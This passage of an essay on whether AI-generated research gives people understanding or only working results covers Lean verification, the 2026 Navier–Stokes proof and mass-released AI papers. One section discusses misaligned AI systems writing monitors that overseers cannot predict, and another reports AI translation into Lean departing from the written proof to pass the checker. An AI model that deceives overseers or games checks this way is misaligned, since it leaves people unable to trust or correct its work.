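# Whether people gain understanding or only working results from AI-produced research

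## The difference between having a result and understanding it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce mathematical proofs, drug candidates, circuit designs and software that work, or that pass every accepted check, before anyone can explain why. Philosophers of science disagree about what people gain from such results. Some hold that science progresses by accumulating knowledge, so each correct new result is progress. Others hold that science progresses when people grasp how to explain or predict more of the world, so a correct result that nobody can explain is only potential progress. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026), by the machine learning researcher Hoda Heidari and the philosopher Aydin Mohseni, takes the second view and begins with an imaginary oracle.

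Suppose an oracle answers any question correctly but gives no reasons. A health ministry asks it for a vaccine against a new virus and gets a formula. The ministry has the use of the result, since it can order doses that will protect the people who receive them. But it doesn't know that the oracle is always right, so it doesn't yet know that the vaccine works. A trial that compares vaccinated volunteers with volunteers on a placebo can settle that, and then the ministry also has warrant, a good reason to believe the result is correct. Even then, nobody understands why the vaccine works. The ministry would have to go back to the oracle or run another trial to learn whether the vaccine will protect against next year's variant, which patients it might harm, or what to change if it stops working.

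An artifact is a working result that people can use without knowing why it works. Verifying an artifact means establishing, by test, replication or machine check, that it is correct or does its job. An artifact is verified but not understood if it has passed the accepted checks but no person can yet explain it.

Long before AI, doctors prescribed drugs that worked for reasons no one fully understood. Carter points out in *The Legibility Problem* that millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin over some seventy years, and researchers still do not fully understand how it works. But metformin came out of a long chain of human work, from herbal medicine through chemical purification to animal studies and clinical trials, and people knew a good deal about it at every stage. A drug from an AI system might have no such history.

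Warrant can also pass from one person to another just by telling. A patient who trusts a good doctor is entitled to believe that a pill works because the doctor says so. Heidari and Mohseni, drawing on earlier work in the theory of knowledge, hold that understanding cannot be passed on this way, because each inquirer has to grasp the matter themselves.

### How to test for understanding

Some philosophers have treated understanding as a mere feeling. Carl Hempel, who did much to shape the modern theory of scientific explanation, regarded it as a psychological by-product of science, according to *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022). This view is partly fair, because people often feel sure that they understand something until somebody asks them to explain it.

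Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science at Radboud University in the Netherlands, also distrusts the feeling and bases understanding on an ability instead. He set out the idea with the philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003) and developed it in a 2017 book. On his account, scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation that fits the evidence, is consistent and rests on a theory they find intelligible. A theory T is intelligible to scientists if they "can recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations", which means they can see roughly what the theory implies before they work anything out. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) repeats this wording and offers it as an objective test.

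*Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (Kitajima, 2025) explains de Regt's criterion with the example of a sealed can of gas over a flame, which goes back to the nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. Someone who thinks of the gas as a crowd of particles can reason, without arithmetic, that heat makes the particles move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often and the pressure rises. A second person might have a program that gives the pressure to four decimal places for any temperature, but no idea what a gas is. This person has far better numbers but does not meet the criterion. If the can springs a slow leak, the first person will expect the pressure to fall because fewer particles remain to hit the walls, but the second can predict this only if the program accounts for leaks.

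Krenn and colleagues chose this criterion because anyone can apply it by looking at what scientists can do, without inspecting their methods or state of mind. They imagine a computer that finds the best material yet for storing energy. Even if the material transformed batteries, the discovery would not count as understanding unless chemists could use the underlying principle elsewhere without computing everything again. Their survey of working scientists also found cases where a computed result led to understanding. In one, a computer search for crystal structures of ammonia under high pressure found an unexpected stable arrangement of alternating NH₂ and NH₄ layers. The researchers recognized this as spontaneous ionization, a familiar process from acid-base chemistry, and chemists can now use that principle to reason about matter under high pressure without running a simulation.

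De Regt offers the criterion only as a sufficient condition, so a scientist who fails it may still understand the theory in some other way. Lawler, in *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility*, a review of the 2017 book, concludes that the criterion therefore cannot be used to decide whether a theory is intelligible. She adds that seeing a theory's consequences looks more like a sign of understanding than a condition for it. Neither point matters much to someone who wants to find out what people have learned from a machine's result, since a reliable sign is enough for that purpose. Another of her objections is more serious. A person who knows only that pressure goes up with temperature, and has never heard of particles, can also predict what the flame will do, so knowing a bare correlation might be enough to meet the criterion. Khalifa (2017), in a review of *Understanding Scientific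 Understanding*, worries that just-so stories, explanations made up to fit the facts, seem able to meet all of de Regt's demands. This is a problem when an AI system can write a fluent explanation of anything. The example of the leaking can suggests a partial remedy, which is to ask about a new case that the correlation or the story did not already cover.

De Regt developed his criterion for physics, where theories are quantitative, and other fields need their own versions. De Regt and colleagues compare what counts as understanding in nine disciplines. Astrophysicists understand a simulation of a star when they can see which features of the model shaped the outcome. Engineers value an explanation of a failure if it shows how to redesign the part. In mathematics, the usual distinction is between proofs that show only that a theorem is true and explanatory proofs, which also show why.

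A schoolroom theorem illustrates this last distinction. The sum of the first *n* odd numbers is always *n*²: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. One proof uses algebra. If the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², then adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)². The claim holds for *n* = 1, so it holds for every *n*. A reader can check each step and still not see what odd numbers have to do with squares. Another proof is a picture of dots arranged in a square. Adding an L-shaped border along two sides makes the next larger square, and starting from one dot, the borders take 3 dots, then 5, then 7. The two proofs justify the theorem equally well, but the picture gives a reader much more help in guessing that cubes behave in a similar way. Each cube grows by a shell over three of its faces, and the running totals of the shells 1, 7, 19 and 37 are the cubes 1, 8, 27 and 64.

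### One person's understanding and a community's

Heidari and Mohseni distinguish three dimensions of understanding. Comprehension is the ability to explain a claim along with its assumptions, methods and limits. Critical assessment is the ability to challenge the claim, weigh it and, if necessary, reject it. Capability retention is a community's continued ability to do and check the work without a particular AI system. They also use these dimensions as the basis of a test for when researchers may delegate a task to AI.

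A student who learned about the odd numbers from an AI tutor could easily have one of these without the others. Suppose the student can draw the dots and explain the borders perfectly. A classmate then claims that the odd numbers from 3 upward also add up to squares, since each is still an L-shaped border. The claim is false because the dot in the corner is missing, so the totals, which begin 3, 8, 15 and 24, are each one short of a square. If the student agrees with the classmate, they have comprehension but have failed at critical assessment. Another student might reject the claim, but only after asking the tutor. That student could not have caught the mistake without the tutor, and a whole class of such students would have retained no skill.

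Heidari and Mohseni expect heavy reliance on AI to weaken people's critical assessment and skills sooner than their comprehension, which they think will often remain achievable. This is plausible because a system that produces a result can often explain it too, and a person can follow the explanation without having practised finding faults or doing the work unaided.

The examples so far concern single people, but most of science is too large for one person to understand. Lawler notes that de Regt's account is mainly about what it takes for a scientific community to understand something. She asks how many members have to grasp the explanation before the community does, and finds no answer in the book. Heidari and Mohseni allow the understanding to be spread over many people, none of whom has all of it, provided that together they can check and contest the result. By this standard, a community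 could understand a long proof in five parts through five groups of specialists, each able to answer questions about one part. But if every group assumed that some other group had read the hard part, the community would not understand the proof, however confident its members felt.

A mathematician may also understand a proof completely but teach it to nobody, so that the community does not understand it, or not for long. Heidari and Mohseni therefore require understanding to be durable, meaning that each new generation of researchers acquires the ability again, so an archive is not enough. In *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026) favour a conception of understanding that includes being able to describe a system so that other people can rebuild the description in their own minds. Their example is the evolution of galaxies. Simulations reproduce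 telescope observations very closely, but astronomers also want to understand which pathways lead to the structures they see and how the large scales depend on the small.

Krenn and colleagues propose a test of understanding based on teaching. A teacher explains a theory and its characteristic consequences to a student, and a referee then questions the two separately. If the referee finds no difference in the quality of their explanations across a range of contexts, the teacher understands the theory. The test was designed to find out whether a machine acting as the teacher understands anything, but it works at least as well for finding out whether the human student does.

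### What Lean checks

In mathematics, verification can now run almost entirely without people. Heidari and Mohseni report that in October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science from an internal model, many with proofs in Lean. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write proofs that a small program checks step by step.

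Lean checks proofs by treating mathematical statements as types. In programming, a type is a kind of object, such as a whole number, and a program that expects a whole number will reject a word. In Lean, a proof is an object whose type is the statement it proves. A proof of "if A, then B", for example, is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A small program at the core of Lean, the kernel, checks under fixed rules that the object has the type its author claims. The kernel examines only the finished proof, so it applies the same rules whether a mathematician wrote the proof over ten years or an AI system found it after a million failed attempts. An author can leave a gap or add an extra assumption, but Lean can list every assumption a proof depends on, so a careful reader will find both.

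Formal verification gives very strong warrant, but only for the claim that a formalized statement follows, as Heidari and Mohseni put it, given the formalization and a checker that people can trust. Formalization is the translation of a statement and its proof into a language such as Lean, and the translation can be wrong.

The twin prime conjecture, for example, holds that there are infinitely many primes *p* for which *p* + 2 is also prime. A correct formal version would say that for every whole number *n*, counting from zero, there is a whole number *p* such that *p* is greater than *n* and both *p* and *p* + 2 are prime. Suppose the translator instead writes that there is a *p* such that *if* *p* is greater than *n*, then both are prime. Then *p* = 0 always satisfies the statement, because zero is never greater than *n* and the condition never applies. The kernel would correctly accept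 a very short proof of this statement, and a careless author could announce the solution of a famous problem. Definitions can also mislead. For the natural numbers in Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0. The kernel can't check whether the formal statement and the definitions behind it express what mathematicians meant, so somebody who knows the subject has to read them and judge. That is usually far less reading than the proof itself.

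Even a perfect formalization does not explain why the theorem is true. The kernel will accept the algebraic proof about odd numbers without needing the picture of the dots. Heidari and Mohseni add that a mathematician who checks a proof line by line may also learn only that the result holds, much as if a reliable source had vouched for it. Still, the machine check may save people a great deal of labour, because readers who can trust each step are free to look for the ideas. Heidari and Mohseni regard verification as the start of the work of understanding.

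### Useful work from a system that may be misaligned

Unlike the oracle in the story, real AI systems might have aims of their own. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, may still do excellent work. Its proofs may pass Lean's kernel and its drugs may cure people, but this is little evidence about its aims, because Lean and clinical trials test individual results, not the system that produced them.

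Overseers, such as a company's safety team or a government regulator, are responsible for judging an AI system and deciding what it may do. Heidari and Mohseni grant for the sake of argument that AI systems surpass human researchers at the core tasks of science. They point out that this would not guarantee that the systems stay accurate in new domains or pursue human ends. Confirming either requires a check that doesn't rely entirely on the systems being examined, and for now that check needs people who understand. Heidari and Mohseni concede that this reason for human understanding would carry less weight if someone solved the alignment problem and could show that they had.

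Useful work from an AI system that overseers don't fully trust could make them better at their job. Such a system might write a monitor, a program that flags suspicious behaviour in other AI systems, that passes every test the overseers can devise. They might study it until they know which signals it detects. They could then predict, without running it, what sort of misbehaviour it would miss, and they could build another monitor themselves, perhaps to use on the system that wrote the first. Or they might install it and move on to the next result. They would then have a working monitor but be unable to predict what it would miss, and when it failed they would have to ask an AI system to repair it, possibly the one they are supposed to be judging.

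People who understand a result and people who only have it start with the same output and the same reasons to trust it, so counting the results delivered or the checks passed cannot distinguish them. The evidence has to come from whether people can later explain the result, find the fault in a bad one, and carry on if the system is withdrawn. When people receive useful work that they could not have produced themselves, from a system they have reason to doubt, do they become better able to judge the next system or more dependent on the present one?

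## The Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 and the weeks spent reading it

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations. Engineers and forecasters use these equations to predict how air, water and blood flow. A large group of AI agents had found the proof in under four days, and Lean had verified a formal version of it. Most mathematicians who looked into it therefore believed the result, but very few could say why it was true.

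### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. If the fluid has constant density, they are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ*u* + *f*  and  ∇·*u* = 0,

where *u* is the velocity at each point and moment. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid as the flow carries it along. On the right are the three things that can accelerate the parcel: differences in the pressure *p*, friction with the neighbouring fluid (*ν* is the viscosity), and an outside force *f*, such as a stirring spoon. The second equation means that nobody can compress the fluid.

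The problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly, without jumps or kinks, can have its speed grow without limit somewhere in a finite time. Mathematicians call this a blow-up, or a singularity. Friction works against it by evening out differences in speed, but the term (*u*·∇)*u* can sharpen those differences, and for about ninety years nobody could prove whether friction always prevents a blow-up. Real water never moves infinitely fast, so a blow-up would mean that the equations stop describing a fluid at that point. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalized sense, but his proof left open whether they stay smooth. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

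The institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements. A and B hold that smooth flows stay smooth forever when no outside force acts, A for a fluid that fills all of space and B for a flow that repeats periodically. C and D hold that a smooth flow can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force to act on it. OpenAI claimed to have proved C and D, with a theorem that does not settle A or B. In the form given in *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026), the theorem is that for every viscosity there is a smooth force, confined to a bounded region and a limited time, that takes a fluid from rest to unbounded speed as *t* approaches 1, while the energy stays bounded.

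Anyone who can choose the outside force *f* freely can make a fluid do anything. They can put any motion that blows up into the equation and set *f* to whatever makes the two sides equal. Normally this *f* becomes infinite along with the speed, which is why the prize problem requires a smooth force. The hard part is finding a flow whose speed becomes infinite while the force it needs stays smooth.

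Even so, many people thought the problem was about a fluid with no external force acting on it. Scientific American called the force an often-overlooked piece of the equations, and Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, described it as a controversial loophole. OpenAI answered the question as the Clay Institute wrote it, but whether a fluid can blow up without an external force was still open.

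### Ten thousand agents and 166 pages

OpenAI used an internal model that it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its best public model. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the effort began on September 1 and covered all the open Millennium problems as well as some easier problems. One of the easier problems was blow-up with no outside force for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without friction. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution, and from time to time used its coding tool Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the rest.

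The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. They finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. By then they had exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimated the computing cost at $6–10 million, based on OpenAI's public prices.

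The resulting paper is 166 pages long, so the agents wrote nearly 800 million tokens for every page. A person who finds a proof usually remembers the false starts and when the main idea began to work, and can explain this to a colleague. The comparable record here was a set of messages too long for anyone to read in full.

OpenAI started after hearing rumours that turned out to be about work by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an employee of the AI company Anthropic. The two had been using AI tools on related equations. Buckmaster believes OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admitted. OpenAI denies having seen their work, but it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped train its models.

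### What readers had learned by late September

Two weeks after the announcement, few mathematicians thought the proof was wrong. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his research, told NPR that the Lean code had compiled as expected and that the community seemed to agree on the result. However, Diario TI's *OpenAI anuncia la resolución del problema de Navier-Stokes mediante IA* (2026) explains that the Clay Institute considers a solution for its prize only after it has appeared in a recognized publication, stood for at least two years and won general acceptance among mathematicians. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

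The same mathematicians had little to report when asked what they had learned. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. Gómez-Serrano thought the paper might help the field after serious rewriting, but said that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much". Buckmaster called it terribly written. His opinion should count for less because he is a rival with a grievance, but he was just as hard on the papers he and Alpöge had rushed out on the same day.

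Gómez-Serrano was also the most specific about the problem. A reader of the paper cannot tell which parts are important and which are routine, or how an idea in one place is used in another. A specialist reading a long proof usually starts with the introduction, finds the two or three new steps, works hard on those, and skims the rest because she could have written it herself. When a paper gives a standard estimate as much space and emphasis as the central idea, she has to work through everything before she knows what she could have skipped.

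Maynard had also signed a statement that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published on September 11. They complained of "misaligned goals" between the AI companies and mathematicians. Maynard told NPR that the problem had never been only about getting an answer, and that the human understanding behind it was what mattered. OpenAI responded on September 21 by setting up an independent advisory group of mathematicians to help review and explain new results. The group has no say in how fast the company pursues those results.

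One of the first reactions to Buckmaster and Alpöge's work suggests that AI-assisted proofs are not inherently hard to understand. On September 8 the two announced a blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. Their proof, too, relied heavily on AI and had been checked in Lean. Terence Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported that Buckmaster had explained some of the key ideas to him over the phone. The written version was poor, but someone had spent weeks working out what was in it and could answer questions, while no one had yet done this for OpenAI's proof.

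### Lean checked one text and people read another

OpenAI released two texts, the 166-page paper in English and the Lean code. The company described the code as a formalization of the results in the paper, and many people took this to mean that Lean had checked the paper. On October 6, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the arguments in the two texts differ in at least two places.

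They begin with an elementary fact, that the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They wrote a bad proof that factors the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². This is wrong, since at *x* = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. Then they asked a chatbot running GPT-6 Astra to translate their proof into Lean. It found the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof, which Lean accepted. Someone who heard only that the formal version had compiled might well conclude that the original proof was correct.

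In OpenAI's case, the first mismatch is in a lemma about undoing a certain kind of derivative. The paper claims that controlling *m* + 4 derivatives of the input is enough to control the first *m* derivatives of the answer. The corresponding Lean theorem is weaker because it requires *m* + 5. The two proofs sum different infinite series. The terms shrink like the inverse third power of the frequency in the paper and the inverse fourth power in the Lean code, which requires one more derivative.

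The second, larger mismatch is in an argument near the end of the paper that two solutions of the same problem must coincide. The argument requires a bound on the effect of pressure far from the centre. The paper and the Lean code use different bounds, and neither can simply replace the other. The paper's bound depends on one measure of the difference between the two velocities. The bound in the Lean code also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and its proof uses different inequalities and a different way of cutting off the distant part of the fluid.

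Bastounis and colleagues trace this to how the translation works. An AI system drafts Lean code from the written proof and revises it until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this process rewards staying close to the written proof, and if that proof has a gap, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

They also argue that faithful translation is in general harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem that no computer program can solve. I would not make much of that here—

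a working mathematician might reply—since the theorem only rules out a program that translates every text faithfully. A patient person can still compare one paper with one file of code, and Bastounis and colleagues did exactly that, with the chatbot's help and a good deal of slow checking by hand.

They also do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Anders Hansen, the Cambridge mathematician who led the work, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, mathematicians have been struggling with a different proof from the one Lean certified.

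The theorem itself is as safe as before. But a reader who gets stuck on page 96 can't assume that Lean has checked that page. She has to decide whether the step is wrong or merely too hard for her, as she would with any unrefereed paper. If she uses the four-derivative bound in her own work, she is relying on a statement that the matching Lean theorem doesn't prove. Translating the Lean code back into English wouldn't help much, because someone would have to check the translation. At a meeting at the Royal Society in London on October 29, Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, said that the AI labs were doing only one part of the job.

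### How the blow-up works

In September, Lei and Ren (2026) rewrote the first half of the construction in what they call a readable and accessible form, in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*. The companion paper, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), followed in November. With the help of these papers, the idea can be explained in four steps.

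The proof starts with a shrinking vortex, in which the fluid spirals inward and the core thins faster than it shortens. In the variables that *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* sets out, the core's radius shrinks like *τ*^(1/2) and its length like *τ*^(1/2 − *h*), while the speed grows like *τ*^(−1/2 − *h*), where *τ* is the time left before the blow-up and *h* is a small positive number. If *h* is 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, then whenever the remaining time falls by a factor of 100, the core becomes ten times thinner but only about six times shorter, and its fluid moves about sixteen times faster. Energy is proportional to the volume times the square of the speed. The volume falls about 630-fold and the square of the speed rises about 250-fold, so the core ends up with only about 40 percent of the energy it had. The speed can become infinite while the energy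 stays finite because the fast-moving fluid takes up less and less volume.

This vortex does not satisfy the equations by itself. Substituting it into them leaves a remainder, which is the outside force the vortex would need. Lei and Ren split this remainder into two parts. One part vanishes faster than any power of *τ* as the blow-up approaches, so it can stay in the final solution as a smooth outside force. The other part is not small, and something in the fluid has to cancel it.

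The proof uses rapid oscillations to cancel the troublesome part of the leftover. A rapid oscillation averages to zero, but its square does not: over a full cycle, cos *x* averages 0 and cos² *x* averages ½. Since the velocity is multiplied by itself in the term (*u*·∇)*u*, small, fast ripples exert a steady push on the large, slow flow. Engineers know this effect from turbulence, where eddies drag on the average flow through a pipe. In the proof, the ripples come in pulses, arranged so that their steady push produces the cancellation.

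But friction damps out fast ripples sooner than slow ones, so something has to keep supplying them with energy. The vortex does this through an instability. Its layers slide past one another at different speeds, and a ripple with the right orientation draws energy from this sliding and grows. If the outside force supplied the energy, it would have to become infinite again, which would defeat the purpose. Because the vortex supplies it, the force can stay smooth while the speed becomes infinite.

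Someone who has followed this much can answer questions that the Lean certificate doesn't address. If the core turned like a solid wheel, its layers would no longer slide past one another. Without that sliding to feed the ripples, the leftover would remain. The construction also doesn't show that a fluid can blow up without outside help, because the fluid starts from rest and part of the leftover is still there as a force. De Regt's criterion requires this kind of reasoning, in which a person sees roughly what follows without doing the calculation. Being able to reason this way is still far short of being able to check all 166 pages.

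The idea also lets mathematicians compare the proof with other approaches. Buckmaster and Alpöge built on a method of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in which, as Tao explains it, mathematicians add ever finer ripples to an existing flow. The larger motion amplifies each new ripple until the ripple takes over, and then the next one follows. Large motions amplify small ones in both constructions, but in the Córdoba–Martínez-Zoroa method the small ripples barely feed back on the large flow, whereas OpenAI's vortex depends on that feedback to cancel the leftover. A fluid dynamicist can use this difference to ask, for instance, which mechanism might survive without an outside force.

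Lei and Ren claim no original mathematical contribution, but they introduced a new, simpler model to explain how the inner core works. Rebuilding a step in one's own way is good evidence of understanding, since it is hard to do by paraphrase. However, the acknowledgements to the second part mention AI tools that helped to prepare and polish the article, and a readable text is weaker evidence of understanding now that AI can also write one.

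Others used the construction before anyone had vouched for the written proof. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) derives, in an appendix, three properties of OpenAI's flow that the manuscript doesn't state in that form, but it states that it did not verify the construction. Being able to draw new conclusions from the definitions is a real part of understanding, and it came within weeks, but it depends on the manuscript being right. In early November there was still, in the words of Plus Maths' Chris Budd, "a lot of confusion about what has actually been proved and how".

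### Blow-up without a force

On November 20, Tao (2026) reported a claimed answer to the question OpenAI had left open. According to *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Buckmaster and Alpöge had used AI heavily to produce a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. If the proof holds, a smooth fluid left to itself can reach infinite speed. The proof would also establish breakdown in the sense of OpenAI's theorem, since a force of zero is a smooth force, and would leave no loophole.

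The proof came with a Lean formalization. Tao described the paper as technically human-readable and its strategy as broadly clear, but he thought it needed more work to become a professionally written proof. So on the day of its release the result rested mainly on the Lean check, much as OpenAI's had in September, though this time an outside expert could already say how the argument went.

The strategy has two stages. First, a computer finds an approximate solution that is discretely self-similar, which means that the flow repeats its own pattern at ever smaller scales, at higher speeds and in shorter intervals. The second stage is a proof that a true solution lies close to the approximate one. The square root of 2 is a simpler example. A calculator gives it as 1.41421, whose square is slightly less than 2, while the square of 1.41422 is slightly more. Squares vary continuously, so an exact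 root must lie between the two numbers, even though the calculator never found it. The second stage is much harder for a fluid, because the unknown is a whole flow and the proof must show that a small error in the approximation cannot grow out of control.

Tao calls this one of the expected paths to the result. Experts already knew the plan and only had to recognize it in the paper. That probably explains much of why they understood the proof so quickly, which is a reason not to credit the writing alone. How quickly people understand a machine's proof depends on what they already know, so a proof by an unexpected route will take longer even if an AI system writes it up well.

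Tao ranked the new results by how well people had digested them and put the Navier–Stokes proof second. First was a proof by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu that the Euler equations blow up without an outside force. OpenAI's agents had already announced a blow-up of this kind in September, with Lean code, so the new proof was news mainly because Tao could call it human-readable without qualification. It too had a Lean formalization. In September Buckmaster had told NPR that his and Alpöge's earlier Euler paper was still not at a level he was happy with. Some ten weeks later, he and his colleagues had a readable proof of a stronger kind of result. They had used AI heavily throughout, but had also taken the time to turn its output into something other people could follow.

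The last item on Tao's list was a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. Alpöge had generated it with an internal AI model, and it existed only as an enormous amount of Lean code.

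## Proofs too long or too many for people to read

Nobody could read Alpöge's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in full, but this had happened before. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, mathematicians at the University of Illinois, used about 1,200 hours of computer time to prove the four-colour theorem. According to the theorem, four colours are always enough to colour a flat map so that countries with a common border have different colours. The computer checked more cases than any person could, and people argued for years about what they had gained from the proof.

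### The four-colour theorem

Suppose some maps need a fifth colour, and consider one with as few countries as possible, so that four colours are enough for every smaller map. Suppose this smallest bad map has a country with only three neighbours. Merging that country into one of them gives a smaller map, which can be coloured with four colours. When the country is put back, its neighbours use at most three colours, so it can take the fourth, and the map doesn't need a fifth. A smallest bad map therefore can't contain such a country. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries reducible if a smallest bad map can't contain it. Appel and Haken planned to list reducible arrangements until every possible map had to contain at least one of them, which would mean that no bad map could exist.

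Every map has a country with five or fewer neighbours, and all the cases up to four are fairly easy. In 1879 Alfred Kempe thought he had dealt with five as well, and although his proof was short and readable, it was eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. Appel and Haken avoided the difficulty by using larger groups of countries, and their final list had nearly 1,500 groups. For each group, the computer went through the ways of colouring the ring of countries around it and checked that each colouring could be extended to the group, sometimes after swapping colours. The largest rings had 14 countries, and there are almost 200,000 ways to colour one, even if it doesn't matter which colour is which.

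So mathematicians understood the plan, and a good programmer could understand the check and write it again. But nobody could explain why every group was reducible, and they knew it only because the computer had checked each one.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians expect to be able to survey a proof, meaning to go through it and see that it works. Nobody had surveyed the proof of the four-color theorem, which relied on a computer. He imagined a brilliant Martian called Simon whom people come to trust so much that they accept "Simon says" as a reason. He thought the computer run was closer to an experiment than to a proof, so anyone who accepted the theorem had changed what "proof" meant. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is only how people find out that they have a proof, so using a computer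 to help doesn't change the concept.

Later work removed most of the reasons for doubt. In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a shorter proof on the same plan, with 633 arrangements. They had first tried to read Appel and Haken's proof but soon gave up. As far as they knew, nobody had fully verified even the part meant for human readers. Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research then wrote out the whole argument, including the programs, in Coq, a system much like Lean, and published an account in 2008. People now have very good reason to believe the theorem. But after fifty years, nobody has found a proof that a person can check without a computer, or a reason why all 633 cases succeed.

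In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), Fields Medalist William Thurston argued that the controversy over the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem came mainly from a wish to understand the theorem as well as know that it was true, rather than from doubt. He held that mathematicians exist to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is one way to do it.

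Thurston's early career had taught him that proving theorems can also hold a field back. In the 1970s he proved many strong results about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. He proved them so fast, and wrote them up so tersely, that other mathematicians left the field and told students to stay out of it. Plenty of interesting questions remained, but people believed Thurston was answering them all. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time teaching others how he thought, and that field grew.

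### 722 papers in one day

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, nearly all from a model it had not made public. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 percent of the problems, or about 234, and special cases of another 27 percent. By October 10 the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal for mathematics at this level. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in an article republished by the Australian Computer Society (ACS, 2026) that the three papers were withdrawn because of an elementary error, which suggested to her that nobody had vetted them properly.

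The sources don't quite agree on the size of the release. Understanding AI, a newsletter, later put it at 706 results. The three early withdrawals are too few to explain the difference, and I have found no published explanation—

so the difference may come down to how each writer separated results from papers. Another apparent conflict is easier to settle. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42 percent of the release, while Lee gives OpenAI's own figure as 300 formalized results. Since 42 percent of 722 is 303, the two agree if the percentage refers to papers.

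That leaves more than 400 papers without a complete machine check, and for these the reader has only the text. One of Lee's senior colleagues tried to read a paper in which OpenAI claimed to have solved one of his favourite problems. He told Lee that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". This is only one reader's report about one paper, but he knew the problem well and wanted the answer.

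Some of the papers also depend on one another. One claims to settle Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether any algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof relies on two other new results in the same release, and no outsider had confirmed either one when Leech and colleagues wrote. A specialist who wants to be sure of the proof also has to check those two papers, which may be outside her field.

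OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs, so readers can seldom find out what the model tried first and why it failed. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing, which is less than a university pays an expert to spend two weeks on one of the papers. The mathematician Kit Yates, in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), expects that producing mathematics may soon stop being the bottleneck. Thurston's colleagues avoided one subfield because he was working too fast in it, and a graduate student in the autumn of 2026 could have decided to avoid most of mathematics for a similar reason.

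Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, was more hopeful in a blog post called "The Mathocalypse". He argued that the ideas in these papers become useful once people understand them. People can use the statement of a theorem much sooner, because they can cite a bound and build on it without reading the proof. Four other papers in the release do this with the release's best-known result, a step towards the Riemann hypothesis. But somebody has to understand the method to use it on a different problem.

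### Zeros, waves and prime numbers

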